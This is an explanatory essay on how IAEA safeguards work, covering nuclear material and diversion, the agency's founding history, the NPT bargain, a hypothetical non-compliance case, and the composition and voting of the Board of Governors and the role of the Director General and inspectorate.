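# The IAEA safeguards system: how the Board of Governors, the inspectorate and member states share authority, and what this offers an international AI agency

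## What the IAEA is and what its safeguards check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It helps states use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It has 182 member states. The newest is Timor-Leste, which the other members admitted in September 2026 (Jornal Económico, *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica*, 2026). The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), a status list dated 24 November, includes it as a member.

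Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and analysis by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA (2025) reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Joining the IAEA and accepting its inspectors are separate acts. The IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) shows 180 members in November 2024, so at least ten of the states under safeguards did not belong to the agency.

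### The material and what "diversion" means

Reactors and fission bombs both get their energy from splitting atoms, and only a few kinds of atom, called fissile, split easily enough to be useful. Freshly mined uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which is not fissile, with a tiny fraction of fissile uranium-235, according to an explainer in The Conversation. Enrichment raises that fraction. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through fast-spinning centrifuges, which separate out the lighter uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched up to 5%, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and above 90% as weapons-grade.

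Reactor fuel is much closer to bomb material than these percentages suggest. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant must remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 7 in 140. Reaching 20% means removing another 105, and going from 20% to 90% means removing only about 27 more. This calculation leaves out the uranium-235 that real plants lose in their waste, and the number of atoms removed is only a rough measure of effort. Still, most of the work of making bomb material is done by the time uranium is enriched enough for a power station.

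The same kind of machine can also make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. A second article in The Conversation estimates that a facility able to make 27 tonnes of commercial reactor fuel could conceivably make one tonne of 90% uranium instead, roughly enough for 20 weapons. *Uranium Enrichment*, from the industry's World Nuclear Association, says that weapons uranium comes from plants specially designed for it. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the difference is in how the centrifuges are arranged. Centrifuges work in linked groups called cascades, and a cascade for weapons-grade uranium is taller and narrower than one for reactor fuel, as Popular Science's *Instant Expert* describes. A state that wanted to switch would probably have to rearrange its plant, but it would not need a different technology.

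The other route is plutonium, which is so rare in nature that states have to make it. It forms in any ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until someone dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Plutonium can also go back into a reactor as fuel, so a reprocessing plant, like an enrichment plant, can have a legitimate civilian use.

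Diversion means taking nuclear material out of declared peaceful use and putting it towards a weapon. A state might remove a little enriched uranium from a fuel plant each month, or hold back some plutonium when it reprocesses spent fuel. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, describes the aim of safeguards in his foreword to an IAEA booklet as early detection, so that the agency can alert the world. The risk of being caught is meant to deter states, since safeguards do not physically prevent diversion. A state can also produce material that it never declared, as Iraq was found in 1991 to have been trying to do. Inspectors need wider powers of access to find such material than to check a declared stock.

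### From the Baruch Plan to the Statute

Governments first considered a much more ambitious idea than inspection. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control the new technology. The American proposal to the commission grew out of a report by a panel under David Lilienthal, on which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the leading technical voice. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the panel wanted an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. This authority would own the dangerous plants and materials, so control would depend less on inspectors. The panel also argued, according to a summary by Los Alamos National Laboratory, that a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats.

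Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, discussing verification afterwards, and keeping the veto. At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's no-veto rule by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a press dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Department of Energy's historians call the plan a dead letter by early 1947, and although theirs is an American account, they record that neither government showed any willingness to change its position. The Soviet Union was racing to build its own bomb, and the United States would not give up its arsenal without controls in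 place. The commission spent years arguing about how much inspectors might see and measure (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*), and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

Eisenhower (1953) made a far more modest proposal to the General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace*. The nuclear powers would each give some uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity. He recommended the scheme because it avoided the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of any attempt at worldwide inspection, although the agency is now famous for its inspectors. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich says the speech was also an attempt to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side.

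The United States drafted the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, with seven other states and sent it to Moscow in July 1955. Twelve states, including the Soviet Union, reworked it in Washington in spring 1956, and 86 took part in the conference that finished it in New York that October. Much of the argument was over who would sit on the governing board. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957.

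The IAEA Statute still provides for the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed. The agency may keep depots of nuclear material, which it must protect against everything from "hazards of the weather" to "forcible seizure", and a separate clause includes guards among its staff. The Statute also provides for safeguards, but in 1957 they covered only what passed through the agency and any other activities that states asked it to cover. A member with its own uranium and reactors could therefore keep them outside safeguards by not asking.

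### The double mandate and the NPT bargain

That changed with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970 (IAEA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party must agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Applying these safeguards became the agency's main job, and most of its inspecting authority now comes from agreements that states sign because the NPT requires them to.

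In exchange, the states without weapons received two promises, set out in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). First, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Second, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, a duty that in practice chiefly concerns the five. The bargain is unequal on its face, since only the states without weapons must accept safeguards. A party may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the IAEA inspects only particular items there.

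The agency's founding purpose has the same two halves, usually called the double mandate. Under the Statute it must try to spread the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology faster and more widely, and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives does not serve military ends. An obvious objection is that an organisation which exists to spread a technology may be slow to raise the alarm about it. But an agency that only policed would have much less to offer the many states that have no wish to build a bomb and little to fear from a neighbour's. The IAEA gives these states help with things like cancer treatment and food safety. The older argument of Lilienthal's panel about technical knowledge also supports the double mandate, since it seems to hold for inspectors as much as it did for owners.

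The IAEA's role in promoting nuclear technology also legally limits its policing role. The NPT requires the IAEA to apply safeguards in a way that avoids hampering a state's economic or technological development, and it sets no limit on enrichment. Under the treaty's text, a state may enrich uranium to 60% if it keeps the material under safeguards and out of weapons. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements over where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins, and that states negotiated this line because there was no clear one in the technology itself.

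### One case, from declaration to Security Council

An invented country, Norland, illustrates the division of labour. Norland has joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and runs a plant that makes reactor fuel. The safeguards agreement it has signed with the IAEA requires it to declare how much nuclear material it has and where. Joining the treaty was voluntary, but Norland must now make a full declaration, and its word alone is not enough to show that the declaration is true.

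Inspectors from the Secretariat, the agency's international staff, visit the plant and compare Norland's records with what they can count and measure. They find less enriched uranium than the records show. Norland's engineers blame a faulty scale, and then officials refuse to open a storage hall. The inspectors can ask again for access, take samples where the agreement allows it, and record what happened. They cannot force their way in or seize the uranium, and their report does not bind Norland.

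If the inspectors conclude that Norland has broken its obligations, the Statute requires them to report this to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Director General heads the Secretariat and works under the Board's authority, but neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any government. He can press Norland's ministers for answers and tell the Board exactly what he cannot confirm. In June 2025, Grossi told the Board that without Iranian help on the open questions the agency "will not be in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use*. The Director General cannot make a formal finding of non-compliance, meaning a breach of safeguards obligations.

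The Board, which consists of 35 member states, makes that finding. If a majority of those voting decides that Norland is in non-compliance, the Board calls on it to comply immediately and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If Norland still refuses, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied through it. It can also recommend that the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, suspend Norland's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. These measures would hurt a country that depends on the IAEA for equipment and training, but Norland would lose very little because it built its plant with its own money and mines its own uranium.

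Compelling a state to comply is left to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply and can authorise force. It may also do nothing, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, a power Gromyko insisted on in 1946. The NPT recognises the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The Council has no standing nuclear inspectorate and relies heavily on the IAEA for the facts.

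The IAEA is nevertheless not subordinate to the Security Council. In its November 1957 agreement with the IAEA, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), the UN recognises the agency as an "autonomous international organization". The IAEA must report non-compliance to the Council and supply the information and assistance that the Council requests. It must "consider" UN resolutions that concern it, but need not obey them. The UN may comment on the agency's administrative budget, but the IAEA's members approve the money. The Board can rule on Norland without the UN's permission, and each Board member has one vote and no veto. A permanent member of the Security Council can therefore be outvoted on the Board over Norland and still veto any sanctions in the Council.

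## How the Board of Governors and the General Conference are chosen and vote

The Board of Governors has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them each year for their nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region. Article VI of the Statute sets out both procedures, which states have argued about since before the agency existed.

### Designated and elected seats

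The sitting Board first designates some members of the next Board, at least sixty days before the yearly General Conference. It names the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials (mainly unenriched uranium). It then adds the most advanced country from each area that has none among the ten. The IAEA Statute lists eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can designate them again without limit.

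Under the Statute, the number of designated seats depends on how many of the eight areas the first ten countries cover. There would be 10 seats if they covered all eight areas and 17 if they all came from one. In practice they leave three areas uncovered, so there are 13.

The General Conference elects 22 members of the Board of Governors for two-year terms, eleven each September. Twenty seats are assigned to particular areas, and two "float" between areas. One floating seat goes to the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other goes to Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. A country in one of the twenty area seats cannot be elected to the same kind of seat for the next term. It can apparently switch to a different kind, since South Korea won elections in both 2021 and 2023, according to the non-profit Nuclear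 Threat Initiative's summary, *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*.

The General Conference elected eleven members of the current Board on 17 September 2026, and they joined the eleven elected a year earlier. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report, names the new members. IAEA (2025) lists the whole Board for 2025–26. Removing the countries elected in 2025 and those that IAEA (2024) names as elected in 2024 leaves the 13 designated members.

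| Area | Area seats in the formula | Elected members serving in 2026–27 | Designated members in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0 | none | Canada, United States |
| Latin America | 5 | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru | Brazil |
| Western Europe | 4 | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia | Russia |
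| Africa | 4 | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo | South Africa |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | Malaysia, New Zealand | Australia |
| Far East | 1 | Philippines | China, Japan |

The elected members fit the formula, with one floating seat in the Middle East and South Asia and the other in South East Asia and the Pacific. Among the designated members, Brazil, South Africa and Australia are presumably the three added for their areas. Mayhew notes in his archival study of the Board's composition that the Board has not specified since the first General Conference which countries fall into which group.

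Brazil appears twice because it shares a designated seat with Argentina. In 2020, Argentina was elected while Brazil held the designated seat (IAEA, 2020). They swapped in 2022 (IAEA, 2022) and swapped back in 2024. Brazil's election in September 2026 suggests that Argentina has taken the designated seat again. This arrangement keeps both countries on the Board continuously, because the bar on immediate re-election does not apply to designated seats.

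One West European seat also changes hands. The same subtraction, applied to the list in IAEA (2023) and the two later ones, shows that Finland held it in 2023–24, Belgium in 2024–25 and the Netherlands in 2025–26. France, Germany and Britain already cover Western Europe, so a fourth country from there can qualify only as one of the ten most advanced in the world in nuclear technology. It seems much more likely that these countries are taking turns than that tenth place moved from Finland to Belgium to the Netherlands in three years.

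Most areas also fill their elected seats by rotation, with the governments in each group usually agreeing among themselves who stands. The wait can be long; Romania returned to the Board in 2025 for the first time since 2010 (Marica, 2025, *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010*).

### How many votes carry a resolution

Each Board member votes through its Governor, who represents a government and is not an independent expert. Most decisions, including findings of non-compliance, need a simple majority of those present and voting. Decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require the same majority to appoint the Director General, change the rules themselves, or reopen a proposal within four months of its adoption or rejection. A proposal fails if the vote is tied.

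Abstentions lower the number of votes needed to pass a resolution, because the rules count only Governors who vote yes or no as "present and voting". If all 35 Governors vote yes or no, a resolution needs 18 votes. If 20 of them abstain, it needs only 8. Two-thirds of the Governors, or 24, must be present for a quorum, but the rules set no minimum number of yes votes. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, 12 members abstained, so 12 yes votes would have been enough; the resolution got 22, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005), a tally of the vote. A government that dislikes a resolution but abstains to avoid offending its sponsors therefore makes it easier to pass than if it had voted no.

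When a decision needs a two-thirds majority and all 35 Board members vote, 24 must agree, so 12 can block it. Western Europe's eight seats and those of the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia total 12. In 1985 Belgium recommended one plan for enlarging the Board partly because it preserved what the Belgian delegate called the "blocking third". He thought no revision could succeed without it, however regrettable that might seem.

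The Board generally meets five times a year, in private unless it decides otherwise. Any Board member, the chair or the Director General can call an extra meeting, normally with 72 hours' notice. NTI records that the Board met on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, to discuss the safety of Ukrainian nuclear plants. States without a seat can put items on the Board's provisional agenda, and the Board may invite them to attend, but they have no vote. The Board's rules of procedure are still called "provisional", as they were when the agency issued the IAEA's *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Board of Governors* (1957).

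The voting rules do not mention consensus, but Governors usually look for a text that nobody will oppose before anyone asks for a vote. In 1970, when the Board had 25 members, 20 of them spoke for the same plan to enlarge it, and only three preferred a Soviet-backed alternative. The Board still sent all five competing plans to the General Conference without recommending any, saying it had found no consensus. The General Conference voted and adopted the plan that the 20 Governors had supported, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions.

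This habit lets small minorities delay decisions, a power the written rules deny them. It is attractive for an agency that depends on governments' cooperation, because a state that has agreed to a text is more likely to act on it than one that has lost a vote. It tends to break down when a majority thinks that waiting would do more harm than an open split, as happened over Iran in 2005. Pressure outside the meeting room can also settle a matter before anyone votes. At the 2025 General Conference, members adopted a disputed resolution on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, while Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft of their own under American pressure, according to NEI Magazine's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025).

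### What the General Conference can decide

Each member state also has one vote in the General Conference. The IAEA's *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference* set the quorum at a majority of members, or 92 of 182, and make meetings public by default. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting. Budget questions, amendments to the Statute and the suspension of a member need a two-thirds majority.

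The General Conference has narrower powers than its size suggests. It elects 22 members of the Board and has real discretion in choosing among candidates. It can also decide questions that the Board specifically refers to it. On most other matters, it acts on what the Board has already prepared. It admits new members only on the Board's recommendation, and it can approve or refuse the Board's choice of Director General but cannot appoint someone else. It can approve the budget, agreements with other organisations and most reports to the United Nations, or return them with recommendations for the Board to resubmit.

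The General Conference, however, has no say in whether the Board reports non-compliance to the Security Council. Thirteen Board members could in principle refer Norland's case to the Council even if most of the agency's member states objected.

The General Conference can debate anything else within the Statute's scope, ask the Board for reports and make recommendations to the Board or to member states. Its recommendations carry political weight but do not bind the Board. States still compete hard for small procedural advantages. A General Committee of 15 checks delegates' credentials and advises on the agenda. In September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna said it had won a seat on the committee despite American efforts to stop it, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat as US bid to block election*, 2026).

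### From 23 seats to 35

The first American draft of the Statute, in 1955, gave the Board 16 members. Five seats would go to the biggest contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five to other leading producers and contributors, and six to elected members. Israel complained that no major international organisation had "so tortuous a method for the selection of its governing body". Burma feared a monopoly, and Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, replied that without the producers there would be no agency.

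India gave the sharpest warning, in March 1956. Its delegate said that if a few industrially advanced countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would bring "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India also proposed a list of eight areas, which the negotiators used as the basis for the final list. The 12-nation group settled on a Board of 23, with 13 designated and 10 elected seats, and India received one of the designated seats in 1957. By 1969, India was welcoming Italy's argument that geography had to be balanced against the need for the most advanced states to participate continuously. India was better placed by then than in 1956, though Mayhew does not accuse it of changing sides.

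African and Middle Eastern states, which at first shared a single area, were unhappy with their representation almost at once. In 1957 their second candidate, Morocco, failed to win a floating seat that some governments believed an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" had promised to their area. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment adding two elected seats to correct this. At the same session it again elected no African country, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which a few Governors described as second-class membership. The amendment took effect in 1963 and raised the Board to 25 members.

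The NPT made the Board's composition a more pressing question, because the states that would have to accept inspection under the treaty wanted more say over the Board. A committee of the whole Board worked on the problem through 1969 and early 1970 and ended up with eight competing proposals. Pakistan suggested that only the nuclear-weapon states deserved permanent seats, if any states did. The United States acknowledged that the agency already had "11 de facto permanent members". In 1970 the General Conference adopted a plan that took effect in 1973 and produced a Board of 34. The plan abolished the seats that had rotated among uranium producers and suppliers of technical help, made Africa an area of its own, and more than doubled the number of elected seats compared with 1957.

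The Board grew to thirty-five seats in 1984 to include China. It recommended the necessary amendment "unanimously and even without any discussion", and China took a designated seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. African and Asian governments, which by then had spent seven years asking for more elected seats without success, noticed how much more easily China had gained its seat.

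Their case had started from the fact that in 1977 Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (about 23%) but only about 15% of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that a country in Africa or in the Middle East and South Asia waited an average of more than nine years between terms on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United States replied that technological advancement and financial support should count as well as geography. Niger's delegate thought it absurd that regions which included the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard, and Bangladesh accused the United States of redefining fair geographical distribution as "abundance of technical knowledge".

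States also disagreed about the Board's size. In a 1987 paper the United States argued that a Board of 44 would find consensus harder, cost more and become less like an executive and more like a legislature. Italy, Spain and three other European states replied that a larger Board would satisfy Africa and Asia and bring in more medium-sized countries without upsetting the existing balance. The American concern was reasonable for a body that prefers to work by consensus, but it applied equally to every seat added earlier, including China's three years before.

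In 1988 a working group under a Brazilian chair looked for an objective way to divide the Board's seats among the areas. It modelled the outcome if each area's share depended on just one of six factors: number of member states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, uranium production or assessed contributions to the agency. The group concluded that the results showed the "futility of adopting any single factor". Its only concrete result was that the Board opened two of its committees to states without a seat. A group of experts set up in 1995 largely agreed on which criteria should count for designation but not on how to weigh them, perhaps because any set of weights would have produced winners and losers.

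### The 1999 amendment

A package under a Canadian chair collapsed in 1997, but a Japanese proposal later led to a compromise. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. This added five designated seats for countries with growing nuclear industries and three elected seats for everyone else.

The amendment has still not entered into force. Like any change to the Statute, it needs acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. As the agency grew, that threshold rose from 96 acceptances in 2007 to 120 in 2025, and with 182 members it is now 122. Only 68 states had accepted by 2025, up from 60 in 2017. At that rate, about one a year, the remaining acceptances would take roughly half a century even if no more states joined the agency.

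The second condition may be harder to meet. The Board must adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those present and voting. This condition came out of a dispute about Israel, which belongs to no area group. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab states that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The following year Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, proposed the 90% threshold and a rule that any later change to the list would require consensus within the areas affected. These terms made the amendment acceptable to the Arab group, but the 90% threshold also allows a little over a tenth of the voters to block it.

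When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft of the list existed, some told him that even having a draft would be too sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

### States without an area

Diplomats in Vienna call a member state that belongs to no area group "arealess". Israel is one of several. An arealess state cannot stand for election to the Board, whatever its nuclear programme or its record with inspectors. Each group decides which states to admit and has no duty to accept any, and neither the Secretariat nor the General Conference assigns states to groups. Some groups include countries from outside the region they represent.

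Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to join an area group. Without one, it could not stand for a seat on the Board, even though it hosts the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, a reserve for making reactor fuel. In 2023 it circulated a list of 17 states in the same position. The General Conference could do little more than encourage the groups to be flexible, which it voted to do by 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions. Some sympathetic states then suggested that any area that left an application unanswered should give up one of its elected seats for a single term. Another paper proposed a specific group for each country, with Israel in Western Europe. Neither proposal made much progress.

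Kazakhstan made progress toward joining an area group only when it threatened an open contest for a seat. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would stand for the Far East seat that the Philippines expected to take. After negotiations on the floor, delegates agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless someone objected before the Board's November meeting. The Philippines got its seat, and Kazakhstan joined the group as agreed. According to Mayhew, twelve member states still had no area in September 2026. The 1999 amendment would require every state to have an area, but most of these twelve have not accepted it.

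### The case for and against the designated seats

Since 2015, Iran has used the General Conference to attack the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. Iran has an obvious interest in weakening a body that judges it, but the membership lists support its description. In 1957 the founders designated ten countries as the most advanced in the world or in their areas: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil, India, South Africa, Australia and Japan. All ten, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union, held designated seats in 2025–26. Germany, China and the Netherlands held the other three.

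Nuclear industries take decades to build, so the designated countries may really be the leading nuclear ones. That would explain most of the list, but not why South Korea, with one of the world's larger reactor fleets, has to run for election while a few West European countries with much smaller fleets share a designated seat. The area rule accounts for Australia, which mines uranium but has no nuclear power stations. The Board itself chooses the designated countries, using criteria it has never managed to weigh, and the countries that benefit take part in the choice.

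The stronger argument for designation is continuity. Safeguards disputes can run for decades, and a Board whose members all left after two years would keep losing the people who understood them. States with large nuclear industries can also send advisers who know how an enrichment plant works. These are good reasons to have some long-serving members, though not necessarily these 13. The arrangement also harms the elected majority less than the word "permanent" implies. When every member votes, the 13 are five votes short of a majority, and they include the United States, Russia and China, which rarely want the same thing.

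Critics of the Board disagree about the remedy. Iran wants a complete redesign, while most of the states that have organised around the arealess problem want the 1999 amendment brought into force, having seen how long it took to negotiate. Britain has replied to the criticism by calling the Board "the Agency's highest policy-making body", and the United States by defending the 1999 amendment as the proper way to change the Board's membership. The American position leaves the Board as it is until the amendment receives the more than fifty acceptances it still needs.

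## The Director General, the inspectorate and what they depend on states for

Article VII of the IAEA Statute makes the Director General "subject to the control of the Board of Governors". Yet it also forbids him and his staff to take instructions from outside the agency, and commits every member state not to try to influence them.

The rules are formally consistent because the Board is part of the agency, while each government that sits on it is an outsider. A majority of the Board can order the Director General to report on Norland, but the American or Russian Governor, acting alone, cannot tell him what to write. However, the diplomats who vote on the order are also the ones forbidden to lobby him, and Article VII sets no penalty for a government that pressures him anyway.

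A leaked cable gives some idea of how this works in private. The American mission in Vienna sent it to Washington in October 2009, after a meeting with Yukiya Amano of Japan, who was about to become Director General. According to the cable, which WikiLeaks obtained and The Guardian published in 2010, Amano described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions, including senior appointments and Iran. This is an American account of what he said, and Amano had reason to flatter the states that had just backed him in a close election, but the remark is still hard to reconcile with the independence that Article VII requires.

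### Who appoints the staff

The Director General has the most freedom from the Board when choosing his staff. Under the Statute he must put efficiency, technical competence and integrity first, but he must also pay "due regard" to geography and to what a candidate's home state contributes to the agency.

On 16 November 2026, Rafael Grossi sent the Board a note proposing Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as his deputy in charge of the Department of Nuclear Energy. The note also named an American to head the Department of Management and a candidate from North Macedonia for a director's post in the Department of Safeguards, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). Grossi offered the Board a briefing but did not need its consent.

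Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 for his part in Russia's attempt to bring the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant under Russian regulation. His agency has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors. Ukraine demanded that Grossi reverse the appointment, and the European Union said it regretted the decision. Grossi replied that he was appointing a person and was not "rewarding a country" (Digges 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). But he also pointed out that a Russian had held the post before, which would be irrelevant if nationality played no part. That predecessor, Mikhail Chudakov, served from 2015 until the IAEA suspended him in September over a book he had published under a pseudonym.

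The Department of Nuclear Energy does not carry out inspections, so Ferapontov will not judge anyone's safeguards record. The case matters more because it shows who controls the Director General. Ukraine and the EU can complain, but only the Board, acting as a body, has that authority.

### Appointment and the present term

The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term with the approval of the General Conference, and the Statute does not limit the number of terms. Grossi is the sixth Director General since 1957, according to the IAEA (2023). Sigvard Eklund of Sweden served for twenty years and Hans Blix, also Swedish, for sixteen.

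These elections can be close. In July 2009 Amano had 23 supporters on the Board, one short of the two-thirds majority he needed. He won when one government abstained, which reduced the votes cast to 34 and made 23 enough. But the Board chose Grossi for a second term by acclamation in March 2023 (Šrámek (2023), in *Statement by the Chair of the Board of Governors*). The General Conference approved the choice that September, for a term from 3 December 2023 to 2 December 2027 (IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2023)).

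Grossi may leave before then, because he is a candidate for UN Secretary-General, but his chances look poor. In the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, seven members encouraged his candidacy and eight discouraged it, including three permanent members who could veto him, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Council had still not agreed on a candidate in early December.

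The candidacy creates a conflict of interest whether or not it succeeds. For months Grossi has needed the goodwill of the Council's five permanent members while reporting on matters in which all of them have a stake. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, brought up the campaign when he objected to Ferapontov. There is no public evidence of a bargain, and three of the five permanent members are hostile to Grossi. The Statute does not require a Director General to step aside while seeking another post.

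### The Department of Safeguards

The Department of Safeguards, one of the agency's six departments, carries out inspections under its own Deputy Director General. It has three operations divisions that send out inspectors, each responsible for a different part of the world. Broadly, one covers East Asia and Australasia, another covers the Middle East, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and the third covers Europe, Russia and Central Asia. A separate office has covered Iran. Field offices in Tokyo and Toronto shorten inspectors' journeys to the many facilities in Japan and Canada.

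Other divisions in Vienna support the inspectors. One processes states' declarations and compares them with satellite images, trade data and published research. Another buys, tests and maintains cameras, seals and measuring instruments. Two analytical laboratories are at Seibersdorf, outside the city. One measures samples of uranium and plutonium taken from nuclear plants, and the other looks for microscopic traces on cloths that inspectors have wiped over surfaces.

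A "state evaluation group" brings these strands together for each country. Its members are departmental staff with the expertise to judge all the information about that state. The group writes a yearly plan of work there and the longer-term approach that determines which inspections the state gets and how often. Several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review the approach before the Deputy Director General approves it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

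An inspector's findings pass through a section head, a division director and the Deputy Director General before they reach the Director General, who signs the report to the Board. These layers make it harder for one careless or compromised inspector to accuse a state wrongly. They also give several senior officials a chance to soften a finding before the Board sees it, and those officials' posts may depend partly on governments' support.

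The Board does not approve each country's plan. When the Secretariat revised its method for writing these plans, it consulted informally with 25 Board members and other interested states, and assured them that the change gave nobody new rights or duties. The Board probably exercises most of its day-to-day control this way, with staff deciding technical questions and explaining their decisions to governments that could object later.

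### How someone becomes an inspector

Inspectors apply for advertised posts, usually after several years in physics, chemistry or nuclear engineering, and then train for some months in measurement, accounting and safeguards law. Most professional staff leave after about seven years, because the agency limits how long they normally serve. The limit spreads posts among nationalities and keeps the staff from becoming a closed group, but the agency also keeps losing people who have learned how a particular enrichment plant works. Many of them came from national nuclear industries and will go back to them.

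Before sending a new inspector to a state, the Director General must get the Board's approval and then propose the person to the state, giving their name, nationality, qualifications and grade. Under the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state has thirty days to accept or refuse. It need not give a reason, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. If the state has signed an Additional Protocol, the inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months of hearing of the Board's approval.

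Governments insisted on this right because inspectors see commercial secrets and could be spies. A country is also unlikely to accept an inspector who is a citizen of a state threatening to bomb it. The agreements allow the Director General to refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections, but they do not specify how many refusals are acceptable.

Iran has made the most visible use of the right to refuse inspectors. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it refused 38 at once, reportedly all from Western countries. The agency said it still had enough inspectors to do the job. In 2010 Iran barred two more, whom it accused of filing a false report. Under the 2015 nuclear deal it agreed to accept 130 to 150 inspectors, but generally only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans.

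The refusals of September 2023 did more damage, although they affected far fewer people. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who specialised in enrichment. Grossi said this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the step disproportionate and unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The number of inspectors a state refuses is therefore a poor measure of how much it is obstructing, because Iran could keep accepting well over a hundred inspectors and still exclude those most likely to notice irregularities in its centrifuges.

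### The regular budget

The Director General drafts a two-year programme and budget. Member states argue over it in the Board's Programme and Budget Committee, usually in May. The Board then recommends a text to the General Conference for approval. The General Conference sets each state's share of the budget every year (IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025)), broadly in line with what states pay to the UN.

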